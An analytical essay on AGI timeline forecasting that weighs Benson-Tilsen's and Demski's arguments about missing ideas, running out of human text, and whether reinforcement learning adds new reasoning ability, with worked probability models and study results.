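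Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out to Benson-Tilsen that some things do work unless something gets in the way. For example, farmers bred better animals without understanding genetics. Benson-Tilsen agrees, but says that breeders start with animals that already work extremely well because of evolution. If AI researchers were mixing and mutating working copies of human brains, he would expect AGI substantially sooner.

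This reply has become weaker since 2023. Reinforcement learning now usually starts from a pretrained network that can already do a lot, and strengthens whichever attempts succeed. This process resembles breeding more closely than training from scratch does. How close the resemblance is depends on whether pretraining captures how people think or only the results they wrote down.

Others say that with so many people trying to build AGI, somebody will find whatever is missing. Benson-Tilsen accepts this as a prediction that people will make progress, but not as evidence that they already know enough. The forecast still depends on how long they take to find the missing ideas.

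Another common claim is that AI needs only one more thing, such as memory, continual learning or self-play. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go through self-play. It played against copies of itself, which gave it an endless supply of practice at a suitable level. Its success doesn't show that researchers have mastered self-play or that the same method will now work for everything, because a useful version of a technique is rarely the most powerful one. Children also learn by playing, and their play is much richer than a board game against a copy of oneself.

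One commenter on the 2025 exchange argued that long-term memory and continual learning were almost the only things language models lacked. Benson-Tilsen answered that people can't conclude a program would be an AGI just because they don't see what else would stop it from being one.

He is right about that, but a limited version of X can still be very useful. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is a crude substitute for how people learn from experience, yet Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) notes that time horizons began growing faster around 2024, when models began to reason at length before answering.

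### The bitter lesson

The AI researcher Rich Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), based on seventy years of work in his field, that general methods that can use more computing power end up beating methods that rely on human knowledge of a particular task, and by a large margin, because computing keeps getting cheaper. He wrote that researchers keep forgetting this because building in human knowledge helps in the short run.

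Benson-Tilsen points out that somebody still has to invent the general methods, so some readers are mistaken to infer that computing power matters and clever algorithms don't. He thinks the missing ideas are very abstract, such as how to organise learning and feedback, and have little to do with any particular task.

Still, Sutton's history makes it somewhat more plausible that only a few ideas are missing. If a few general methods have achieved this much with enough computing, a few more might be enough. Demski thinks the choice of method has mattered less than how much ingenuity and computing people put into it. He makes the strong claim, without giving evidence, that genetic algorithms, which mutate candidate solutions and keep the best, do about as well as deep learning for the same effort.

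### Evolution and AI training

Evolution found the ideas behind human intelligence without understanding any of them. Benson-Tilsen argues that it succeeded because it searched very widely for a very long time and had unusually good feedback.

Suppose a mutation slightly changes how a person's brain grows and makes them better at raising children twenty years later. The feedback from natural selection covers the person's whole life, so it favours mutations that improve thinking at any timescale, whether in half-second reactions, five-minute decisions or five-year projects.

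AI training gives most of its feedback on single tasks, which are very short compared with a life. Researchers face a similar limit when they choose between methods. They can do many small training runs but few large ones, so they notice and fix the problems that show up in small runs. Benson-Tilsen grants that quick feedback is an enormous advantage, and expects people to reach AGI about a million times faster than evolution did. But he expects the systems they build in the meantime to be very good at whatever short tasks can teach and poor at the rest. Demski agreed with all of this.

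Since then, AI has learned to complete software tasks that would take a person a week. Redwood Research predicted in 2026 that by the end of the year, AI would succeed half the time on software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, provided the tasks are easy to check and need few new ideas. If training on short tasks were the whole problem, AI should have had much more trouble with long ones.

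Benson-Tilsen's contrast involves more than task length, though, because he says that training also favours tasks with clear results and tasks that resemble one another. Redwood Research's forecast leaves out work that needs new ideas or is hard to check, which is where Benson-Tilsen would expect AI to be weakest. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the difference between tidy and messy work as one of the four biggest open questions in AGI forecasting.

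### Rerunning evolution on computers

If evolution could find the ideas by blind search, people could in principle run a similar search on computers instead of thinking of the ideas themselves. Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing this would take in her 2020 report on biological anchors. According to Epoch AI's summary, the report treats computing power as a key bottleneck. It starts with several guesses, based on biology, about how much computing AGI would need, then works out when developers will be able to afford that much.

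Her evolution anchor covers all the computation in animals' nervous systems, from the first neurons to modern humans. She assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that each performed roughly 10,000 operations a second, about as many as a nematode worm. Together they would perform 10^25 operations a second, or about 10^41 over several hundred million years.

Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, estimated an upper limit in a different way. They took the energy the Earth has received from the Sun and asked how much computation it could have powered. The limit would be 6 × 10^40 operations if everything converted energy into computation as efficiently as a human brain, and 2 × 10^40 at the efficiency of the whole human body. Both figures are a little below Cotra's.

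Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Kaplan, its chief science officer. Getting from 10^26 to 10^41 requires fifteen tenfold increases. If better chips were the only source of growth, and computing power per dollar kept doubling every two years, this would take about a century.

Benson-Tilsen agrees that a large enough artificial evolution would eventually produce AGI, but he doesn't expect one soon. Somebody would have to design the simulated world, and he thinks most attempts would produce almost nothing, because the creatures would never get far beyond the abilities their designers had built in. The designers could simulate the world in more detail, but that would take more computing. They could also take shortcuts, but a shortcut might remove something that intelligence needs to evolve. He also objects that evolution needs a great many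 generations in sequence, which extra machines can't speed up much.

Cotra's figure also leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate this but made little progress. The evolution anchor is best read as a rough upper bound on the computation AGI could need, and Benson-Tilsen's objections suggest that even this bound is less secure than it looks. But the bound is already so far above the computation used in present training runs that raising it would hardly change a forecast for the next fifteen years.

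Cotra's other anchors required much less computing, and her report put the median date for AGI around 2050. Astral Codex Ten now considers that at least a decade too late, mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress. She expected better algorithms to make computing about 30% more effective each year, largely because of a study of image recognition, but the actual figure was about 200%. Together with some smaller errors, this led her to expect effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. John Crox put the measured growth rates into a later version of the model, by Tom Davidson, and got 2030.

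Cotra's critic Eliezer Yudkowsky had expected new ideas to change AI so much that effective compute would stop being a useful measure. Astral Codex Ten finds that this had not happened by 2026, so researchers have made a lot of progress since 2020 without a revolution in the field. However, the corrected date of 2030 still assumes that present methods will produce AGI once they have enough effective compute, and better data on growth can't test that assumption. The AI Futures Project notes that in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used a similar calculation, based on the brain's computing power, to predict that AGI would arrive in 2010. By 1999 he had moved the date to 2040.

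### How many ideas, and how quickly?

Benson-Tilsen suggested in 2023 that a proper model might start with a mixture of Erlang distributions. An Erlang distribution describes the waiting time for a given number of events, in this case ideas, that happen at random but at a steady average rate. He would then stretch the result to account for changes in the number of people doing original research.

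If AGI needs *k* more ideas, and *m* is the number we expect to arrive in some period, the chance of getting all *k* in that period is:

1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + … + m^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

Suppose one idea arrives per decade on average, so *m*, the expected number over fifteen years, is 1.5. If three ideas are missing, the chance of having them all by then is 1 − 0.223 × (1 + 1.5 + 1.125), or 19%. A forecaster who doesn't know whether one, three or five are missing can calculate the chance in each case and average the results.

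| Average wait for an idea | Period | One missing | Three missing | Five missing | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5 years | 39% | 1% | under 0.1% | 14% |
| 10 years | 15 years | 78% | 19% | 2% | 33% |
| 5 years | 5 years | 63% | 8% | 0.4% | 24% |
| 5 years | 15 years | 95% | 58% | 18% | 57% |

These inputs are only illustrative. Doubling the rate raises the fifteen-year chance from 33% to 57%, and assuming five missing ideas instead of one lowers it from 78% to 2%. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on the rate and the number of missing ideas, but nobody has measured either, and people don't agree on what counts as one idea.

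Over five years, nearly all the probability of AGI comes from the case where only one idea is missing, which makes Benson-Tilsen's lowest figures hard to reconcile with his professed ignorance. If one idea is found per decade on average, a forecaster who gives a 10% chance that only one is missing must already give AGI about a 4% chance within five years. To get down to 1%, they have to be at least 97% sure that more than one is missing.

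Benson-Tilsen could reply that the ideas come much more slowly. If one came every fifty years, being 90% sure would be enough. He could also object that the model has AGI arriving on the same day as the last idea, which leaves no time to turn that idea into a working system. But these are further claims about how AI research works, and they need their own evidence.

### Bridges and horses

Demski accepts that AGI needs ideas that hardware doesn't supply, though he expects them to be easier to find. He denies that this means AGI is "a long way off". Steel doesn't turn into bridges by itself either, but that doesn't mean the next bridge is decades away, because people are trying to build it.

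Benson-Tilsen replied that builders do make a bridge far more likely, and likely to come sooner. But anyone who says the world's first bridge will be finished within a few years needs to know what a bridge requires and how many of those requirements the builders have worked out. Ideally, that person would also have seen a proof of concept for the main parts.

That is a good reason to distrust a confident short timeline, but it doesn't justify the step Demski rejected, because someone who doesn't know what the first bridge requires can't tell whether it is near or far off.

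Demski asked Benson-Tilsen why he thought something big and hard was missing, and Benson-Tilsen answered, "Fundamentally it's priors." He argued that complicated things that work don't usually appear just because the materials are there, just as a big vat of amino acids doesn't come to life.

He also offers his own comparison, to someone who sees the number of horses pulling a carriage double from one to two to four to eight and predicts that horses will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become that powerful, but engineers had to invent several other technologies first. He argues that any one line of progress runs into diminishing returns, and that overall progress continues only because people find new lines to pursue.

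The comparison works against the claim that present methods will be enough by themselves, but less well against someone who extrapolates a trend without assuming which ideas will sustain it. Vehicles kept getting more powerful after horses reached their limit because inventors came up with replacements. If AI researchers do the same, AI capabilities could stay on trend through several changes of method, though it is doubtful whether the replacements will arrive in time to keep up the present pace.

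### Trying again after each failure

Mateusz Bagiński, who attended a live debate between Demski and Benson-Tilsen, raised an objection borrowed from arguments about AI safety. When optimists about safety answer each danger as it comes up, pessimists reply that the fatal danger will be one nobody has thought of. Bagiński argued that Demski was similarly suggesting a fix for each weakness of AI that Benson-Tilsen named, and so should expect weaknesses that nobody has named yet.

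Demski replied that the two cases differ because researchers trying to make AI more capable can fail as often as they like, while a single failure in safety might kill everyone. A failed training run costs some money and shows researchers what to try next. He compared capability research to whack-a-mole with infinite retries. He added that AI might become able to speed up AI research before researchers had fixed all of its other weaknesses.

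Bagiński answered that the weaknesses may all have a common cause. If so, fixing them one by one may never remove that cause, or may take far longer than the time available. He accepted that unlimited retries would probably succeed eventually, but Demski had given a 60% chance of success by 2030.

Retrying makes success more likely, and Demski reasonably argues that researchers may discover the common cause by studying the weaknesses they fix. But a forecast also requires an estimate of how often new ideas arrive. Demski noted that AI companies had made two big changes to their training methods in recent years, adding training on human ratings in 2022 and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks in 2024. At one such change every two years, the Erlang model gives a 92% chance of finding all the missing ideas within five years if there is one, 46% if there are three and 11% if there are five.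 The average is 49%, close to the 50% and 60% that Demski started with.

The same model can produce roughly Demski's forecast or one much closer to Benson-Tilsen's, depending on whether those two changes count as ideas of the kind AGI needs. Demski thinks progress depends less on once-in-a-century insights than Benson-Tilsen supposes. He points out that engineers often make an algorithm ten or a hundred times faster by finding several small improvements, and that AI researchers get quick feedback on what works. Benson-Tilsen doesn't think AI companies are working on the important ideas at all, so for him their speed hardly matters.

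Demski also worried about the rate. At one change every two years, there was time for only one or two more before growth in computing slowed, unless AI began to speed up the research. By the end of the exchange, he had lowered his estimate for 2030 to about 30%.

### A god of the gaps

Demski also worries that the missing ideas are a "god of the gaps". The phrase comes from theology, where critics use it for crediting God with whatever science has not yet explained, a role that shrinks as science explains more. Someone can likewise say that whatever AI can't yet do is fundamental, then pick something else once AI learns to do it. Demski thinks "creativity" is especially open to this, because almost any discovery can look obvious afterwards.

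Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (2025) expresses certainty that something is missing from current AI, but admits to not knowing what. The candidates are memory, continuous learning, and perhaps judgement and insight, though all are debatable. What was missing was also getting harder to describe as AI improved.

Benson-Tilsen has a serious reason for now treating conversation as weaker evidence of general intelligence. Before ChatGPT, most people would have taken a machine that could hold a conversation as strong evidence of general intelligence. When ChatGPT appeared, he says, they rightly concluded that AI was surprisingly general, but they should also have concluded that conversation requires less general intelligence than they had thought. Demski roughly agrees, since he had expected such fluent conversation to come with much more real understanding.

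But if a person makes that correction after every success, no success will ever count. The usual way to prevent this is to say beforehand what would count. Benson-Tilsen has made some predictions of this kind, such as that language models probably wouldn't do insightful science on their own within the next few years. He is less willing to accept a standard test. He argues that benchmarks miss the abilities he cares about because they tend to use short tasks with clear answers. This is a reasonable complaint, but it makes the claim that important ideas are missing harder to check.

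### Does wide uncertainty mean a long timeline?

The final step of the argument infers long timelines from ignorance. In his essay *broad timelines*, Toby Ord defends the first half of this step, that most people should have a wide distribution. His main reason is that well-informed people disagree. A forecaster with a narrow range has to assume that most of the others are mistaken, even though someone equally well placed will see things more clearly about half the time. Many of those who disagree also come from different fields and have evidence that no one person can judge.

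The individual experts are unsure too. Ord compares forecasts that Kokotajlo, Cotra and the economist Ege Erdil made in 2023 of when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but each forecast covered so many years that the three overlapped a lot.

Demski says that his median AI timeline was decades when he had been talking to Benson-Tilsen, and only a few years when he had been talking to Kokotajlo. This suggests that the evidence does little to settle which timeline is right.

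However, disagreement is an imperfect guide. Benson-Tilsen himself worries that many people who expect AGI soon are copying one another, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. Some of the people Ord cites have also changed their minds since 2023. By the time he wrote, Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later and Erdil had moved his earlier.

The second half of the argument, which infers a long timeline from wide uncertainty, is weaker. Suppose a forecaster is sure only that AGI will arrive between one year and a hundred years from now. If every year is equally likely, the chance that it arrives within ten years is about 9%. The forecaster could instead treat a wait of one to ten years as being as likely as a wait of ten to a hundred, which is a natural choice for someone who doesn't know even roughly how long the wait will be. Then the chance is 50%. Both forecasts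 are wide, and ignorance alone is no reason to prefer one to the other.

In a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimated the chance of AGI without considering how AI works. He used only how long people had been trying to build AGI, how many researchers were involved, how much computing they had used, and the fact that they had not succeeded by the end of 2020. He took his starting assumptions from comparable cases and common sense. His central estimate, according to Epoch AI's summary, was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036.

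That is within Benson-Tilsen's range of 3% to 10%, so his 2023 forecast was reasonable for somebody who knew little about the technology. But Davidson left out all the abilities AI gained after 2020, which even Benson-Tilsen thinks should shorten timelines somewhat. How much depends on whether those abilities show that researchers have found most of the important ideas, and uncertainty alone can't settle that.

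Ord's forecast is wide, with an 80% chance that transformative AI will arrive between 3 and 100 years from now, but his median of 2038 is decades earlier than Benson-Tilsen's. Some people dismissed Cotra's report because any such forecast could be wrong. Astral Codex Ten points out that the report was wrong, but that AI progressed faster than it predicted. Ord compares a minister who picks the most convenient plausible date to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

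## How much of recent progress comes from imitating human data?

AI's gains since 2020 are evidence that researchers have found important ideas about intelligence only if those ideas produced the gains, which may instead have come from human writing. People have written down much of what they concluded over centuries of thinking, and pretraining gave language models a large part of it within a few years. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks this explains the models' rapid improvement, and he concludes that nobody should extrapolate that improvement past the point where human text stops adding to it.

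Benson-Tilsen says that past growth gives no reason to expect the same growth after the text runs out. He doesn't say that AI will stop improving then, or that it can never outperform people.

### The upstream dam

Abram Demski began his exchange with Benson-Tilsen by comparing language models to students. He thought GPT-1 wrote like an elementary-school pupil in 2018, GPT-3 like a high-school student in 2020, and GPT-4 like an undergraduate in every subject at once in 2023. He put Claude 3 Opus, a year later, at graduate level. He argued that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that it would be no coincidence, because people wrote the training data. Demski accepted that this defeated his argument as he had stated it.

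Demski then offered his picture of water rising behind a dam of unknown height. Benson-Tilsen added a second dam further upstream, whose gate stands for training on human text. Somebody opened that gate a little, then a lot, and now it is fully open. The water downstream has risen quickly because of this flow, which can't get any stronger. Other tributaries have dams too, and Benson-Tilsen doesn't know how many there are, when they will open or how many would have to open to cause a flood. He agrees that the rising water is alarming, but thinks people can't predict the date of the flood by extrapolating from the recent rise.

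In the analogy, the water keeps rising after the gate is fully open, but the flow stops increasing. This gives a reason to expect AI progress to continue, but more slowly than exponentially. How well the analogy fits depends on how much human text is left to train on and how much of recent progress came from other sources.

### How much human text is left

Language models process text as tokens, which in English average about three-quarters of a word. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that people have made about 300 trillion tokens of usable text public. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate leaves out text too poor to train on and allows for the benefit of training on the same text more than once. If trends continued, developers would be using the whole stock sometime between 2026 and 2032, or slightly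 sooner if they trained small models on extra text, which costs more in training but makes the models cheaper to run.

A rough calculation suggests much of the stock is still unused. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and a common rule of thumb is that a fixed amount of computing produces the best model at about twenty tokens per parameter. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. A run of 10^26 operations would use about 18 trillion tokens, or 6% of the stock. With a hundred tokens per parameter, it would use about 41 trillion, or 14%.

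Developers had probably not used all the available human text when Benson-Tilsen wrote in 2025. They have presumably used the best text already, and models may learn less from the rest. But pretraining loss has kept falling at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so pretraining is still improving models, whether because of more text or better algorithms.

This only postpones the problem. Carl Shulman's figures for chips and budgets imply that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows 5.6-fold a year. At that rate, the largest runs would need all 300 trillion tokens two to three and a half years after reaching 10^26 operations. Villalobos and colleagues argue that progress could continue after that if developers train on text that models generate, or find ways to learn more from each token. People learn from far less text, so some kind of mind can clearly learn more from each token.

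### Why imitation has a ceiling

A network in pretraining scores best when its probabilities match what people write. Suppose nine out of ten answers to a physics question on the internet contain the same mistake. A network that gives the mistaken answer a 90% probability will score better than one that gives 90% to the correct answer. The network may well learn which answer is correct, since that helps it predict what experts write, but pretraining doesn't train it to favor correct answers.

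The ceiling can be above the level of any one person, though. A model can learn from specialists in every field, which no person has time to do. Some text also contains facts its writers got by measurement. A chemist can copy a melting point from an instrument, but a network that has to predict the number needs to know some chemistry, and to predict every such number it would need to know more than the chemist. Demski therefore puts the limit of pretraining at whatever people can produce in bulk "by any means", rather than what they can work out in their heads.

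A model could also go beyond its sources by reasoning from them. At the debate between Demski and Benson-Tilsen, an attendee, TJ, suggested that language models could eventually reach the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning every conclusion that follows from what people already know. Demski thinks a model that got there would beat all human experts at questions within their expertise, and would arguably be quite dangerous even without the creativity that Benson-Tilsen finds missing. But he said the models he had used were nowhere near it. They reminded him of students who had memorised a textbook without doing the exercises. They could explain category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, as well as a textbook does, but they made basic mistakes when he asked them to apply it in a slightly unfamiliar way.

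Benson-Tilsen thinks this is because texts mostly contain the results of thinking and leave out how the writer got there. A few mathematicians, such as George Pólya and Jacques Hadamard, wrote about how they and others found their ideas, but most publish only a tidy proof. The missing part includes a huge number of failed ideas and half-formed combinations that the writer dropped almost at once. People couldn't write all this down if they tried, because they don't notice most of it. As an example of the limits of introspection, he points out that nobody has used it to discover how long the brain takes to reabsorb serotonin. A network that learns from finished proofs gets only the results of the search, so he concludes that its training doesn't teach it the process of discovery.

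Demski agrees that making a language model larger won't by itself lead it to simulate the brains of the people who wrote its training text, but he disagrees about how much this matters. He thinks that for a model to learn good habits of thought, it must be able to represent them and its training must select for them. He expects developers to achieve both fairly soon by doing more of what they already do. The two men nearly agreed that their whole dispute depended on this point.

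Reinforcement learning makes Benson-Tilsen's point less damaging than it would be if models were only pretrained. A model working on a checkable problem writes out its own false starts, and training strengthens the ways of searching that lead to correct answers. Developers therefore don't need a record of how people search, and the model's way of searching needn't resemble a person's. But the method requires problems that a computer can grade and attempts short enough for the model to make many of them, so developers can't use it to train a model directly on a task like founding a new field of mathematics.

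### The missing update

The imitation argument also affects how much we should infer from what AI can already do. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen argues that language models should have shown people that such impressive behaviour requires less general intelligence than they had supposed. He thinks people failed to draw this conclusion, which he calls the "missing update".

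Suppose, with invented numbers, that before ChatGPT you gave any new AI system a 1% chance of having general intelligence. You were sure a system with general intelligence could hold a conversation, and you gave a system without it a 0.1% chance of doing so. Then you meet a system that converses fluently. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it has general intelligence is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001), or 91%. But if a system without general intelligence has a 50% chance of learning to converse from trillions of words of human conversation, the chance is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5), or 2%.

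The whole difference comes from one assumption about what a machine can do by imitation. To test that assumption, we need to see what the machine can do besides converse fluently. If a person talks sensibly about category theory, we can infer that they would recognise the same structures in a new setting and could say what would change if one property were removed. Benson-Tilsen argues that this inference fails for language models because developers have optimised them for tasks that are short, easy to score and well covered by examples. He considers AI-generated pictures a comparable achievement, and says people find them less impressive because they are used to computers producing intricate images but not intricate text.

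Demski, who in 2016 privately gave deep learning a 50% chance of being the right approach to AGI, agrees with some of this. But he sees another possible explanation for why fluent conversation came without the understanding he had expected. The first aeroplanes flew poorly, and nobody concluded from them that flight required less than people had thought. Perhaps fluency and understanding are linked, and people were wrong only to expect both to arrive at the same time.

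If Demski is right, the odd failures should shrink as models improve, whereas if Benson-Tilsen is right, models should keep failing wherever they have few examples to copy, however fluent they become. In mathematics, the evidence has moved towards Demski. His examples of failure came from 2025 and earlier, and he hadn't tried the category theory questions on reasoning models. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. It couldn't have copied these solutions, because nobody had written them down.

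The missing update is still good advice about any task with plenty of examples, such as passing a professional exam, but it gives no reason to discount success at a task that nobody has completed. Such successes in mathematics, however, may owe more to reinforcement learning than to anything the models absorbed from text, because a computer can check the work.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

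Training on human ratings raises the limit on a model's performance to the best answers that people can recognise. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks raises it to whatever a computer can grade or, as Demski puts it, to things we can test. Benson-Tilsen asked what he meant by a test, and whether it counted when Demski tried his own new ideas about category theory on a model and watched the model fail. That was informative, but no computer could have graded it.

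Even if the ceiling is high, training may not get anywhere near it. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen correct solutions that the model already produces at least occasionally. So perhaps this training merely makes models more reliable at things they had already learned from human text.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. This shows how reliable the model is when *k* is one, and gives a rough idea of which problems it can solve at all when *k* is in the hundreds.

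In a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model, which has had pretraining but no reinforcement learning, solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After reinforcement learning, the model solves A in 60% of attempts but never solves B.

| Attempts at each problem | Base model, A | Base model, B | Base model, average | Trained model, A | Trained model, B | Trained model, average |
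|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| 10 | 40% | 18% | 29% | over 99.9% | 0% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 87% | 93% | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The trained model is much more useful to somebody who wants an answer on the first try. But the base model can solve both problems if it gets enough attempts, and the trained model can solve only one.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion. They tested the base and trained versions on six sets of problems, from school arithmetic to the AIME, a difficult American competition. The trained models did better with one attempt, but as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every set. On the Minerva set, the 32-billion-parameter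 base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts each. In a separate run with a 7-billion-parameter model, training raised the one-attempt score on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but reduced the share that the model could solve in 256 attempts.

A model that makes hundreds of attempts might reach the right number by luck, so the researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 school-arithmetic problems it had solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. For 24 of them, at least one attempt contained a valid chain of reasoning. They found the same pattern in problems that involve pictures and in programming, where a model can hardly pass a whole set of tests by guessing.

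On the hardest AIME problems, the base model's successful attempts often contained long chains of reasoning in which it checked and reconsidered its work. This counts somewhat against Benson-Tilsen's view that the process of thinking isn't in the data, because pretraining had already taught the model some of that process, at least for competition mathematics.

The study also compared six reinforcement learning algorithms. With each one, the trained model's score on a single attempt remained more than 40 percentage points below the base model's score with 256 attempts. So even if this training never adds a new ability, it could improve models a lot by making them reliable at what they can already do.

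Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one, did expand the range of problems a model could solve. A 7-billion-parameter model that learned from the much larger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base version however many attempts each was given. This suggests that models still gain new ways of reasoning mainly by copying, though this one copied another AI.

Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to the training methods of the time and left open whether a much longer run would change it. *ProRL* (2025) reported that a longer run could, because a small model given longer and more carefully controlled reinforcement learning solved some problems that its starting version had failed in every attempt.

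#### Why impossible problems teach nothing

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why the standard method gets stuck. In a widely used algorithm called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at a problem and gets a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. The algorithm then scores each attempt against the others:

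score = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the successful reasoning more likely and the rest less likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero. (Developers add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) The model therefore learns nothing from problems it fails on every attempt, even though those are the ones that could teach it something really new.

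To get past this, Cai and colleagues gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts the model needed. They picked ten problems that the model had solved only after more than 32 attempts, and ten that it had failed to solve in 256. A stronger model supplied worked reasoning for these twenty. The original model trained on that reasoning, then went through ordinary reinforcement learning on a wider set of problems. The researchers repeated the process three times.

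Tests of this method used five base models with seven or eight billion parameters, two years of AIME problems and another standard problem set. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 percentage points, which fits Yue and colleagues' findings. With the teacher's help, the share rose by 9.8 points over the base models.

Both sides can use this result. Reinforcement learning alone didn't extend what the models could do, and the new material came from a teacher whose knowledge presumably came largely from human text. But the models needed little help, and if a few dozen worked examples are enough to bring a new class of problems within reach, developers don't need another internet's worth of text. They do need a teacher that can already solve the problems, and there may not be one at the frontier of knowledge.

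#### When demonstrations work better

Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared reinforcement learning with imitation on the narrow task of diagnosing why an AI training run has failed. They generated 1,877 artificial cases of 30 types, which a program could grade. In a pilot, training on 1,200 worked demonstrations brought a model's score on the hard cases to 0.785. Fifteen steps of reinforcement learning from the base model raised the score only from 0.311 to 0.314. Because fifteen steps is a very short run, the pilot is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

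In the full experiment, demonstrations again accounted for most of the improvement. Reinforcement learning afterwards added only a little, on cases that differed from the training cases. Most of the errors that remained after the demonstrations were the same in every attempt, so the algorithm had no success to compare with the failures, as Cai and colleagues describe.

Other experiments have found the opposite. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared training a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 5,000 worked mathematics solutions with training it by reinforcement learning on 5,000 mathematics problems. Training on the solutions lowered the model's score on a standard mathematics test from 71.6 to 65.8, while reinforcement learning raised it to 79.8. Reinforcement learning also raised the model's score on a programming test from 58.5 to 82.9 and, more surprisingly, on a test of open-ended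 chat from 26.5 to 64.2.

Mathematics problems can't have taught the model much about programming or chat, so its improvement in those areas probably came mostly from abilities it already had but wasn't using. Its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, was 43.4 both before and after reinforcement learning, as we would expect if the training helped the model use its existing knowledge without adding to it.

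#### What these experiments leave out

Most of the evidence therefore suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning, in small models and fairly short runs, mainly brings out abilities that pretraining or a teacher supplied. This is much less clear for the best AI systems. The largest model in these mathematics experiments had 32 billion parameters, and AI companies train their leading models for longer and on more varied tasks, including some where the model acts many times before it gets a result. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison on those systems because the companies rarely release the base versions.

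Pass@k can also miss new abilities. Suppose a project takes 500 steps and all of them have to go right. A base model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish about one project in 140 billion, while a trained model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will finish 61%. Given three attempts at any single step, both models would almost always succeed, so a test on single steps would show no new ability, even though only the trained model can, for practical purposes, do the project.

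Mistakes matter less in real projects, since a model can notice one and go back. But the point helps explain how time horizons could grow so fast even if reinforcement learning teaches models few new ways to reason. Benson-Tilsen could fairly reply that his argument isn't about reliability. If a project needs an idea that the model would never have, the model won't finish it even if it gets the other 499 steps right.

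### The speed-up of 2024

AI progress has sped up. If models had improved mainly by absorbing human text, we would expect progress to slow as developers used up the best of it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to earlier data on four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted the later data. On three of the measures, including METR's time horizons, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all the others. Reasoning models started higher and have improved two to three times as fast.

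The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no speed-up. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't concentrated on in recent reinforcement learning. The three measures that did speed up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers. We would expect this pattern if reinforcement learning caused much of the speed-up. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change there would be hard to detect.

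One of the three measures is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. As of September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score grew by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. We can use Epoch's fitted lines to estimate how far AI has risen above the older, non-reasoning trend. The best score rose about 29 points from that trend's level in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

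| Part of the rise | Points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| What the older trend would have added | 11.1 | 38% |
| The jump when reasoning models appeared | 4.7 | 16% |
| Faster growth after that | 13.5 | 46% |

About three-fifths of the rise is therefore above the older trend. The calculation doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused all of that, because it divides the gains by date rather than by cause. Within a few months, developers began doing more reinforcement learning, having models write out long reasoning, and giving them more computing power for each answer. Epoch AI doesn't separate the effects of these changes. Pretraining also kept improving and may have contributed to the faster growth.

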